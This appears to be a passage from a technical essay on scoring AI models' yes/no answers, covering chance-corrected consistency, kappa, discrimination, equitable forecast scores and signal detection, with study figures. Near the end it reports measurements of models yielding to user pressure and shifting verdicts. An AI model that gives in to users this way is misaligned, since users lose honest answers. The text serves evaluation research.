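That average isn't directly comparable to the 75.3%, which was the model's highest raw consistency at any length. Its raw consistency over all lengths was 57.3%. A high figure can mean little because of the model's habit of saying "yes". In a separate run on rows of up to 32 names, Qwen3.5-9B said "yes" to 96% of the original questions and 92% of the reworded ones. Two unrelated sets of answers with those rates would agree 89% of the time.

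The correction can also reverse a comparison. Jiang and Zhai tested GPT-5.4 on rows of 2,048 names with four levels of reasoning effort. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two wordings, and the expected consistency is calculated from the two published figures next to it.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Raw consistency | Expected consistency | Corrected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
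| None | 67.3% | 60.5% | 57% | 0.08 |
| Low | 58.8% | 82.5% | 82% | 0.05 |
| Medium | 73.3% | 68.5% | 64% | 0.13 |
| High | 79.5% | 67.0% | 58% | 0.21 |

With low effort, GPT-5.4 had the highest raw consistency and the lowest accuracy. The expected consistency of 82% implies that it gave the same word about 90% of the time. After the correction, low effort ranks last and high effort ranks first, the same as when they are ranked by accuracy.

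Corrected consistency does not measure knowledge, however. On rows of 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were consistent on 67.3% and 67.0% of pairs. Their accuracies were also similar, as were their pair accuracies (56.8% and about 55.5%), but their corrected consistencies were 0.30 and 0.16. The correction lowered GPT-5's score more because GPT-5 favoured one word more strongly, by about 73 to 27, compared with 63 to 37 for GPT-4.1. A tester who cares only about how many pairs a model gets right has no reason to prefer GPT-4.1 by that much.

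The correction is also unstable when a model almost always gives the same answer. If every answer is "yes", the expected consistency of paraphrases is 1 and the corrected value is undefined, so a model with the most extreme yes bias can't be scored. If nearly every answer is "yes", a few "no" answers can change the value greatly. For example, if a model gives four "no" answers among the 400 in 200 pairs, its corrected consistency is −0.01 when they fall in four different pairs, 0.49 when two share a pair and the other two are in separate pairs, and 1.00 when they fill two pairs.

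### Option adherence after the correction

On negated pairs, a model that accepts every offer answers "yes" half the time, so q is 0.5 and the expected consistency is 0.50. The correction leaves the model's actual consistency of 1 unchanged, because (1 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 1.

A model that knows every answer also gets 1, as does a model that rejects every offer. All three models have the same yes-rate and the same consistency, so no score computed from only those two numbers can distinguish them. The correction removes yes bias because yes bias changes q, but option adherence leaves q at one half, the same value that a knowledgeable model's balanced answers produce.

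Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus half of any agreement above the level expected from the model's yes-rate. Their training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with higher rewards. For any one prompt, all correct answers received the same reward and all wrong answers received the same lower reward, so the bonus had essentially no effect once the method rescaled the rewards.

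They then changed the method to compare answers across all versions of a question. The bonus raised raw consistency by 1.8 points in one training run and by 0.2 in another, where the effect could have been zero. It mostly favored the same answers as the reward for correctness, because when a model's answers to paraphrases differed, the majority answer was usually right.

The same design would do more harm with negated pairs. If the bonus used 2q(1 − q) as its baseline, a model that accepted every offer would receive an extra 0.25 on each answer, whether or not the offer was correct. The reward for correctness would still be larger, but the bonus would not discourage the model from accepting every offer.

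### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters, uses the same general formula but keeps their rates of "yes" answers separate. If the raters say "yes" at rates q₁ and q₂, the expected agreement is q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the two rates, as Jiang and Zhai do.

Ratings in *FactoryBench* show how large the correction for chance can be. Three models judged 6,617 written answers as wrong, partly right or right, and pairs of models agreed on 91.5% of answers on average. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Scott's pi to more than two raters, was only 0.60. The models marked most answers as wrong, so they would have agreed about 79% of the time if they had assigned the same proportions of labels at random.

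For pairs of questions, the two "raters" are the model's answers to the two wordings. Jiang and Zhai show that on paraphrases, pooling raises the expected agreement by (q₁ − q₂)²/2, which lowers the corrected score of a model whose yes-rate changes with the wording. On negated pairs, pooling lowers the expected consistency by the same amount, which raises the corrected score.

The difference is largest for option adherence, which produces many "yes" answers to one wording and few to the other. The table gives expected results for negated pairs, calculated from the definitions.

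| Strategy without knowledge | Consistency | Corrected, pooled yes-rate | Corrected, separate yes-rates (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept 90% of offers, deciding afresh each time | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Accept 70% of offers, with the same decision in both wordings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accept every offer | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

Kappa is clearly better than the pooled version in the second row. The model says "yes" to 90% of the affirmative questions and 10% of the negated ones, and two unrelated sets of answers with those rates would be compatible 82% of the time. But kappa can't remove an arbitrary decision that the model repeats. In the third row, the model has no idea which offers are correct, but it treats each one the same way in both wordings. In the last row, the expected consistency is 1 and kappa fails to give any value, which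 at least warns the tester that something is wrong. (A later section discusses what the assumption of independent answers involves.)

Kappa can also compare a model's answers with the answer key. If the key is 80% "yes" and the model always answers "yes", the expected and actual agreement are both 0.80. Kappa is therefore 0, rather than the 0.60 that rights minus wrongs would give.

With negated pairs, kappa depends on what the tester compares. Suppose again that 80% of the offers are correct and the model accepts them all. If the tester compares the model's "yes" and "no" answers with the key, each set is half "yes" and half "no", so the expected agreement is 0.50. The model is right 80% of the time, which makes kappa 0.60. If the tester instead compares whether the model accepted each offer with whether the offer was correct, the model's acceptance rate is 1, the expected agreement is 0.80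 and kappa is 0.

This second way of counting also helps with the model that knows 60% of the pairs and guesses consistently on the rest. Like the model that accepts everything, it is right 80% of the time, so the best-constant-policy baseline gives both of them 0. But it accepts only 68% of the offers, which lowers the expected agreement to 0.61 and gives a kappa of 0.49. Kappa recognises that it knows something, though it understates the 60%. (Youden's index, which a later section covers, gives 0.60.)

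### Requiring the same success many times

Testers can also avoid estimating a baseline by asking each question in many versions and giving credit only if the model gets them all right, on the theory that it is unlikely to do this by guessing.

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, do this by changing the options of multiple-choice questions without changing the question or its right answer. They shuffle the options, replace a wrong one with "none of the above", or keep only the right answer and one wrong one, with or without "none of the above". A question with five options has 26 versions.

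They calculate three numbers. The first is the share of questions for which the model is right in at least a share c of the versions. With c = 1 it must be right every time, and this stricter accuracy can be called B. The second, the consistency index, compares B with the ordinary accuracy A on the original questions. The third, "consistency-rebalanced accuracy", multiplies the two:

- consistency index = 1 − (A − B)
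- rebalanced accuracy = A × consistency index

For GPT-4o on medical examination questions, B was at least 0.10 below A. A medical version of Llama 3 had an ordinary accuracy close to GPT-4o's, but it was so inconsistent that its rebalanced accuracy was less than half its ordinary accuracy. The two models differed much more in rebalanced accuracy than in ordinary accuracy.

Cavalin and colleagues argue that full consistency rules out random guessing, and their argument holds for uniform guesses. A five-option question has 26 versions, of which ten have five options, eight have three and eight have two, so the probability of guessing all of them correctly is about 1 in 16 trillion.

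The final multiplication, however, restores some of the credit for guessing. A model that guesses on five-option questions has an ordinary accuracy of 0.20, a B of practically 0 and a consistency index of 0.80. Its rebalanced accuracy is still 0.16, so only B comes close to removing the credit for luck.

None of these formulas removes the effect of a stable preference. Suppose a model always picks the longest option, and the right answer is the longest in 40% of the questions (an invented figure). In those questions, the right answer stays the longest when the options are shuffled or wrong ones are removed, as long as "none of the above" is shorter. The model is right in every version of them, so A and B are both 0.40. Its consistency index is 1, and its rebalanced accuracy stays at 0.40, twice what uniform guessing would score on the original questions.

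The same calculation applies to yes-or-no questions asked in two wordings, if A is the accuracy on the affirmative questions and half of the offered options are correct.

| Strategy | A | B | Consistency index | Rebalanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "yes" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Flip a coin for each question | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Accept every offer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

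Adding more wordings would lower the coin-flipper's B towards 0, to 0.13 with three wordings and 0.06 with four. A model that accepts the same offer in every wording would stay at 0.50 no matter how many wordings the tester added.

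## Scores that compare correct offers with incorrect ones

Repeating an offer in new wordings can't expose a model that accepts it every time, but adding incorrect offers can. If a model accepts that Canberra is the capital of Australia and also accepts that Sydney is, its answer about Canberra is no evidence of knowledge. Discrimination applies this comparison to a whole test. Let r be the acceptance rate for correct offers and w the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. (These are the earlier symbols for keep rates, because keeping a shown answer means accepting it.) Then:

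- discrimination = r − w
- balanced accuracy = (r + 1 − w) ÷ 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on correct offers, which it should accept, and its accuracy on incorrect offers, which it should reject. It equals (1 + discrimination) ÷ 2, so the two scores always rank models in the same order. Medical researchers call discrimination Youden's index, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it for diagnostic tests in 1950. Weather forecasters call it Peirce's skill score.

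### Why every constant policy scores zero

Discrimination is 0 for a model that accepts every offer (r = 1 and w = 1) and for one that rejects every offer (r = 0 and w = 0). A model that accepts 70% of offers at random has an expected rate of 0.70 for both correct and incorrect offers, so its expected discrimination is also 0. The offer base rate doesn't appear in the formula, so these results hold whether 50% or 99% of the offers are correct. The score is undefined only when a test has no correct offers or no incorrect ones, because one of the two rates can't be calculated.

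A model that always says "yes" accepts the affirmed offers and rejects the negated ones. If half of the correct offers and half of the incorrect offers are negated, it accepts half of each and has a discrimination of 0. The wordings need this balance because the same model would have a discrimination of 0.60 on a test that affirmed 80% of its correct offers but only 20% of its incorrect ones.

Applying the general correction for chance to balanced accuracy, with a baseline of 0.50, also gives discrimination. This baseline is right for all the habits in the previous section, so the tester doesn't have to know which one the model has, as they would with pair accuracy.

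The same holds for models that know some of the answers. The paper *Evaluation* (2020) calls discrimination "informedness" and explains that a system that makes an informed decision with some probability and guesses the rest of the time has a discrimination equal to that probability. If a model knows a share k of the answers and accepts a share g of the other offers, whether correct or not, then r = k + (1 − k)g and w = (1 − k)g, so r − w = k. The table applies this to the model that knows 60 of 100 pairs.

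| Habit on the 40 unknown pairs | Accepts correct offers | Accepts incorrect offers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Flip a coin for each question | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Accept the offer | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Reject the offer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

These values don't change if 80% of the offers are correct, as long as the model knows the same share of correct and incorrect ones. The precision of the estimate does change. For a model with r = 0.90 and w = 0.40, a test of 1,000 independent questions gives a standard error of about 2.6 points when half of the offers are correct and 3.6 points when 80% are, because the second test has only 200 incorrect offers.

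In revision tests, discrimination is the keep rate on right answers minus the keep rate on wrong ones. A model that always keeps its answers scores 0, as does one that always changes them. The selective model in the earlier example, which kept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, scores 0.50 at any initial accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75, higher than the 0.66 it got when both kinds of question counted equally, because balanced accuracy counts abandoning a wrong answer as a success even if the replacement is also wrong.

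### Tornado forecasts and equitable scores

Weather forecasters faced this problem in the 1880s, when John Finley published tornado forecasts for the United States. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) gives the counts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times. Overall he was right 96.6% of the time, but someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

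Charles Sanders Peirce published the formula for discrimination in the same year, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, or 54.9%, and gave false alarms on 72 of the 2,752 other occasions, or 2.6%. His forecasts therefore have a discrimination of 0.52, while never forecasting a tornado scores 0.

In 1992 the meteorologists Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy turned this idea into a general requirement, which they called equitability. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) divides Gandin and Murphy's definition into two parts. First, all constant and random forecasts must have the same expected score, usually zero. Second, the score must be a weighted sum of the four possible outcomes, with weights that depend only on the base rate.

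Those two conditions are enough to derive discrimination. Suppose a test awards some number of points for each of four outcomes: accepting a correct offer, accepting an incorrect one, rejecting a correct one and rejecting an incorrect one. If b is the offer base rate, the points must satisfy three equations:

- accepting everything: b × (accept correct) + (1 − b) × (accept incorrect) = 0
- rejecting everything: b × (reject correct) + (1 − b) × (reject incorrect) = 0
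- answering perfectly: b × (accept correct) + (1 − b) × (reject incorrect) = 1

One of the four unknowns can be chosen freely. The numbers of correct and incorrect offers are fixed, so a tester can add points to both outcomes for correct offers and subtract an offsetting amount from both outcomes for incorrect offers without changing any total. The tester can therefore set the points for rejecting an incorrect offer to 0. The equations then give 0 for rejecting a correct offer, 1/b for accepting a correct one and −1/(1 − b) for accepting an incorrect one. The average over all questions is r − w. Any other score that meets both conditions is discrimination on a different scale or with a different starting point.

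Hogan and his co-authors consider only the first condition essential. Without it, a random guesser can score higher than a skilled forecaster. For example, if 80% of the offers are correct, a model that accepts 70% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones has an accuracy of 0.72, while accepting everything gets 0.80. Despite its name, the widely used "equitable threat score" does not meet the condition. It gives random forecasts a positive expected score, which falls below 0.01 only with more than about 30 forecasts.

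A forecaster who tries to maximise an equitable score may have to choose the less likely answer. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) points out that the best strategy under Peirce's score is to warn whenever the probability of the event exceeds its base rate. In a yes-or-no test, accepting an offer that is correct with probability p changes the expected score in proportion to p/b − (1 − p)/(1 − b), where b is the proportion of offers that are correct. This is positive only when p is greater than b. If 80% of the offers are correct, a model that is 70% sure of an offer should therefore reject it to maximise its score, even though the offer is probably correct. If only 10% are correct, the model should accept an offer that it considers 20% likely to be correct.

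*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) shows that the same thing happens with a broad class of equitable scores. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about tomorrow's rain may have to issue different forecasts because one works in a dry climate and the other in a wet one. This matters more when developers train a model on the score, or use it to choose a threshold for saying "yes", than when a tester scores answers that did not depend on the scoring rule.

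A tester who scores the model's probabilities instead of its answers may also have to choose between a proper score and an equitable one. A score is proper if forecasters can't improve it, on average, by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that a large class of scores can't be both proper and equitable. Taggart and Loveday have since constructed exceptions by dropping the assumption that scores change smoothly. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider it more important for a probability score to be proper, but they regard equitability as highly relevant to plain yes-or-no forecasts.

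### Discrimination and kappa

Cohen's kappa, which meteorologists call the Heidke skill score, also gives 0 to a model that accepts everything, provided the tester compares acceptance with correctness. Kappa and discrimination can differ for models with some knowledge, but they are equal in the following example. Suppose 80% of the offers are correct, and a model accepts 90% of correct offers and 40% of incorrect ones. It accepts 80% of all offers and is right 84% of the time. Chance agreement at those rates is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Its discrimination is also 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

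Another model accepts 70% of correct offers and 20% of incorrect ones, so its discrimination is also 0.50. But it accepts only 60% of all offers and is right 72% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.56, and kappa is 0.16 ÷ 0.44 = 0.36.

A formula from Hogan and colleagues explains the difference. If s is the share of all offers that the model accepts, then:

kappa = discrimination × 2b(1 − b) ÷ (b + s − 2bs)

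The multiplier is 1 when the model accepts as many offers as are correct (s = b) or when half of the offers are correct. Otherwise, the model's acceptance rate can raise or lower kappa, depending on the share of offers that are correct. The table applies this formula to the same two models on three tests.

| Acceptance rates, correct and incorrect offers | Discrimination | Kappa, 20% of offers correct | Kappa, 50% correct | Kappa, 80% correct |
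|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

When most offers are correct, kappa favours the model that accepts more often, and when most are incorrect, it favours the one that accepts less often, although neither model has changed. Discrimination measures how much more often a model accepts a correct offer than an incorrect one. Kappa measures how much the model's answers agree with the key on a particular mix of offers, beyond the agreement expected from its acceptance rate. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, describes Finley's two scores in similar terms, as a 52% ability to separate tornadoes from other cases and a 36% improvement in accuracy over random chance.

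*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to prefer discrimination when choosing an AI judge. Developers often use a judge to estimate how frequently other models do something, such as break a safety rule. If the true frequency is x, the judge's estimate is r·x + w·(1 − x). So when two models' true frequencies differ by 10 points, the estimates differ by 10 points multiplied by r − w. With a judge whose discrimination is 0.60, the estimated difference is 6 points, and with one that flags everything, it is zero.

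One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge A has higher discrimination (0.61 against 0.49) but lower accuracy (85% against 90%). Kappa, calculated from their counts, is also higher for Judge B (0.42 against 0.38). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation did not include kappa.

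Collot and colleagues argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the tester has an answer key. That seems too strong, since discrimination is itself balanced accuracy corrected for chance. Their better objection to kappa is that its value changes with the share of violations in the sample. Their argument also requires a judge to have the same error rates on every model it evaluates, which it would not have if it favoured responses from related models.

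Discrimination can be high even when most acceptances are wrong. Finley's score was 0.52, yet 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms, because tornadoes were so rare that a 2.6% false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct tornado forecasts. Judge A was likewise wrong about two thirds of the responses it flagged. Someone who has to act on each "yes" needs to know how often a "yes" is wrong, as well as the discrimination.

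### Four accuracies and a floor

The test by Hasan and colleagues provides the figures needed to separate discrimination from both response habits. Its prompts describe invented situations, such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party." A valid question asks whether it is true that Savir might be there, and an invalid one asks whether it is true that he is certain to be there. Both kinds of question come in affirmative and negated forms, which makes four groups, or cells, and the researchers report each model's accuracy in all four. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results mostly reflect direct answers.

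The researchers average the groups that share a correct answer, which gives formulas for the yes bias and the competence floor:

- Acc(Yes) = (valid affirmative + invalid negated) ÷ 2
- Acc(No) = (valid negated + invalid affirmative) ÷ 2
- Bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No)
- Floor = the lower of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No)

Always answering "yes" gives a Bias of 1, and always answering "no" gives −1. The table shows five of the 29 models and, for comparison, the score for accepting every conclusion.

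| Model | Valid, affirmative | Valid, negated | Invalid, affirmative | Invalid, negated | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 0.675 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.994 | 0.636 | 0.648 | 0.491 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.812 | 0.620 | 0.449 | 0.224 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.710 | 0.887 | 0.239 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 0.095 |
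| Accept every conclusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Some of the valid patterns depend on assumptions about probability words that a careful reasoner could dispute. Nine models still had a Floor above 0.5 without the two most disputable patterns, and ten did with only the least controversial patterns.

A model that accepted every conclusion would get a Floor of only 0.5, but its overall accuracy would be about 73%, because 11 of the 15 templates are valid. (The earlier figure of 77% gave each pattern equal weight, but one valid pattern and one invalid pattern come in two versions.) Its accuracy would be higher than that of 24 of the 29 models, including GPT-5.4-mini at 65.6%.

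### Separating knowledge from two habits

Three contrasts between the four accuracies measure different things:

- discrimination = (sum of all four accuracies) ÷ 2 − 1
- yes bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No)
- option adherence = average accuracy on valid questions − average accuracy on invalid questions

Discrimination is again r − w. The average accuracy is r on valid questions and 1 − w on invalid questions. The contrast for option adherence is r + w − 1, which is 1 for a model that accepts everything, −1 for one that rejects everything and 0 for one that always says "yes". The yes bias is twice the lean calculated earlier for the AI judges, because it subtracts the share of "no" answers, rather than one half, from the share of "yes" answers.

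These values, apart from the published Bias, are calculated from the four accuracies.

| Model | Discrimination | Yes bias | Option adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Accept every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Qwen3 0.6B could hardly tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, and its answers mostly reflected a strong yes bias. Sonnet 4.6 told them apart much better and had only a slight yes bias, but it was more accurate on valid conclusions than on invalid ones.

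The contrasts also show what it takes to pass the Floor. Acc(Yes) and Acc(No) lie half the yes bias above and below the balanced accuracy, so:

Floor = (1 + discrimination − size of the yes bias) ÷ 2

A model therefore exceeds 0.5 only if its discrimination is larger than its bias towards "yes" or "no". Gemma 3 12B passes with a discrimination of 0.05 because it has almost no bias, while GPT-5.4-mini fails with 0.25 because it is strongly biased towards "no". The Floor is useful to someone who needs reasonable accuracy on both kinds of answer, but it is a poor way to rank models by how well they recognise valid conclusions.

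This also changes how to read the paper's headline result that 20 of the 29 models did not exceed the Floor's chance level. Discrimination was positive for 23 of the 29, though five of those scored below 0.04 and may have little or no real ability. The lowest score, −0.61 for DeepSeek-R1 7B, is misleading because 61.5% of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no" and the researchers counted them as wrong. They also report a strong negative correlation (−0.82) between the Floor and the size of the bias, but part of it arises because the Floor's formula subtracts half of the bias.

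A second possible floor is the lower of a model's accuracies on valid and invalid questions. It could detect the option adherence that the first one misses. Seven of the nine successful models would exceed 0.5 on this floor too, while Gemma 4 12B would score 0.498 and Gemma 3 12B would score 0.34.

Hasan and colleagues also calculated a floor from the affirmative questions alone. In this version, a model that always says "yes" scores 0, and so does one that accepts every offered option, because the two behave identically when no question is negated. Ten models passed, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 E4B, but Gemma 3 12B failed.

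The contrasts explain overall accuracy too. If b is the share of questions about valid conclusions, then:

overall accuracy = 0.5 + discrimination ÷ 2 + (b − 0.5) × option adherence

Gemma 3 12B had an overall accuracy of 61.5%, which is 11.5 points above 50%. About 9 of those points come from its higher accuracy on valid conclusions, which make up most of the test, and fewer than 3 come from discrimination.

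The Qwen3 family shows how a change of habit can hide an improvement. The last three columns come from the same calculation.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Discrimination | Yes bias | Option adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.7% | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.9% | 0.12 | −0.57 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.9% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.5% | 0.15 | −0.39 | 0.14 |
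| Qwen3 32B | 71.8% | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.16 |

From the 8B to the 14B model, overall accuracy rose by less than a point while discrimination doubled. The 14B model was less likely to accept conclusions, which held down its accuracy on a test where most conclusions were valid. The yes bias shrank unevenly as models got larger and changed direction three times, while option adherence showed no clear trend.

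### When incorrect offers are harder

A model can have positive option adherence without any tendency to accept offers if the invalid questions are harder for it. Suppose a model can answer 90% of valid questions and 10% of invalid ones, and guesses on the rest without favoring the offered option, with a 50% chance of being right. It gets 95% of the valid questions and 55% of the invalid ones right, so its option adherence is 0.40. Its discrimination is 0.50, the average of the two shares it can answer without guessing. The yes-bias contrast is less vulnerable to this problem because each side of it includes one valid and one invalid group, and one affirmative and one negated group.

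Difficulty clearly affects accuracy on this test to some extent. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 68.3% on the invalid step from "probably" to "certain", about as high as on several valid patterns. It was only 44.7% on the step from "might" to "probably" and 42.8% on the conjunction fallacy, the inference that two things are probably both true because each is probably true. All three inferences are invalid, so a habit of accepting every conclusion would have lowered accuracy on each of them.

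The wording of the conjunction fallacy also affected how often models rejected it. One version described two people who would each probably attend an event, and the other described one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. On affirmative questions, Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fallacy 96% of the time in the two-person version and 56% of the time in the one-person version. Qwen3 14B's rates were 100% and 4%. A general tendency to accept offers can't explain such large differences between arguments with the same logical form. At least part of these models' apparent option adherence must come from mistaking some invalid conclusions for valid ones more often than others.

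## What the corrections assume about the answers

Discrimination and the corrections for chance recovered a model's knowledge exactly in the worked examples because those models answered every question either from knowledge or from a single habit, and the habit didn't depend on the topic or on whether the offered option was correct. Real models can break each of these conditions, sometimes with large effects on the score.

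### Unknown answers are independent guesses

The expected consistency of paraphrases, q² + (1 − q)², assumes that a model's two answers are independent. Whether they are can depend on how the tester selects answers. Suppose a model's answers are unrelated to the truth, but it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the rest, and rewording a question doesn't change the probability of "yes". If the tester samples answers from these probabilities, the two answers agree 50.5% of the time and the corrected consistency is 0.01. If the tester always takes the more probable answer, as many evaluations do, the answers agree every time and the corrected consistency is 1.

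Independence also fails if the first answer is in the model's context when it gives the second, since the models Huang and Zhang tested repeated an answer in their context more often than they would have given it in a fresh draw. Asking the two questions in separate conversations removes this dependence, but not the dependence that comes from always taking the more probable answer.

### One lean applies to all questions

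Suppose a model says "yes" to every question on half of the topics and "no" to every question on the others, and "yes" is correct half the time in each topic. Its item accuracy is 50%. Its yes-rate across all topics is 0.5, so the expected agreement between paraphrases is also 0.5. The actual agreement is perfect, so the corrected value is 1, the same as for a model that answers every question correctly. Calculating the yes-rate separately for each topic would make the expected agreement 1 in every topic and leave the corrected value undefined.

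The problem remains when the habit is weaker. Suppose the model says "yes" 90% of the time on half of the topics and 10% of the time on the other half, deciding each answer independently. Its answers to two paraphrases of a question then agree 82% of the time. The corrected value is 0.64 with the pooled yes-rate and 0 with a separate rate for each half. In general, when the yes-rate varies between questions, agreement exceeds the pooled expectation by twice the variance of those rates. Knowledge makes the rates vary, because a knowledgeable model says "yes" to true claims and "no" to false ones. A habit tied to the topic also makes them vary, and the formula with the pooled rate counts both kinds of variation as consistency.

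Discrimination avoids this problem if every topic has the same share of correct offers. Suppose instead that all the questions are affirmative, and that 80% of the offers are correct in the topics where the model always says "yes" and 20% are correct in the topics where it always says "no". The model then accepts 80% of all correct offers and 20% of all incorrect ones. Its discrimination is 0.60, even though it gives the same answer to correct and incorrect offers within each topic.

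### The habit is the same for correct and incorrect offers

For discrimination to equal the share of answers a model knows, the model must know the same share for correct and incorrect offers and guess in the same way on the rest. Suppose a model recognises 90% of correct offers but can rule out only 10% of incorrect ones. The table shows how its score depends on what it does when it doesn't know.

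| Share of unknown offers accepted | Accepts correct offers | Accepts incorrect offers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. In the extreme case, a model recognises a share k of correct offers and can never rule out an incorrect one. If it accepts a share g of the offers it doesn't know, then r = k + (1 − k)g and w = g. Solving for k gives (r − w) ÷ (1 − w), which is the general correction for chance with w as the baseline. A tester therefore has to decide whether knowledge helps a model reject wrong offers as well as accept right ones.

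A model can also guess differently on correct and incorrect offers. Suppose it can correctly judge 60% of each kind and guesses on the rest, where it might accept famous cities more often. If it accepts 80% of the incorrect offers it guesses on and 50% of the correct ones, its discrimination is 0.48 instead of 0.60.

Models can perform unevenly on the two kinds of case. On the decision tasks built by Zhuang and colleagues, Clef 27B was right in 76.7% of the cases that contained a planted problem and 32.7% of those that didn't, while Perplexity Decider was right in 80.9% of each. Clef may have been better at spotting problems than at confirming their absence, or it may have reported problems whenever it was unsure. The two accuracies are not enough to tell which.

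### Bias adds a constant to the yes-rate

Many tests try to remove yes bias by asking a question in two opposite ways and averaging the verdicts. Huang and Zhang did this with their moral stories, asking whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. They measured the bias as:

yes/no bias = P("yes" to "wrong?") + P("yes" to "acceptable?") − 1

A model with no preference for either word scores 0.

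Suppose a model would judge an action wrong 70% of the time, and a yes bias adds 20 points to each yes-rate. It then says "yes" to "wrong?" 90% of the time and to "acceptable?" 50% of the time. The yes-rate for "wrong?" (90%) and the no-rate for "acceptable?" (50%) average to the correct 70%. But if the model would judge the action wrong 95% of the time, the first yes-rate can only rise to 100%, while the second rises from 5% to 25%. The average is then 87.5%, 7.5 points too low, and the measured bias is 0.25 instead of 0.40. Huang and Zhang point out that averaging cancels a bias fully only if the bias is additive and both yes-rates can shift by the full amount.

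This matters in tests of pressure from users because the bias changes under pressure. Without pressure, the bias was at most 6.6 points in either direction on the moral stories. With pressure, it moved clearly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of a model and a user's line, and towards "yes" in nine. The largest change was −26.4 points, when a user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that they were certain of the opposite verdict. On arithmetic problems, the average change was −13.5 points when the user was fairly confident and −19.5 when the user was certain.

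A test with only one phrasing includes half of that change in its measure of how often models give in. Even the average of both phrasings may be affected. When models replied freely, their ranking by how far they yielded to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking by how far they yielded to a bare challenge. With yes-or-no questions, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 when the researchers averaged the phrasings. It was 0.34 when they used only the phrasing in which changing the verdict meant saying "yes", so a shift towards "no" couldn't inflate it.

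### Know-or-guess and signal detection

The linear corrections all follow from a know-or-guess model, which allows no partial knowledge. In this model, a greater readiness to accept offers when the answer is unknown raises both acceptance rates by the same amount, so discrimination does not change.

Signal detection theory assumes instead that every offer produces some amount of evidence on a continuous scale. Correct offers produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The model accepts an offer when the evidence exceeds a threshold, and its habit is the position of that threshold. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, two numbers describe the model:

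- d-prime = z(r) − z(w)
- criterion = −½ × [z(r) + z(w)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. D-prime is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive value means the model accepts less often than it would with the threshold at the midpoint.

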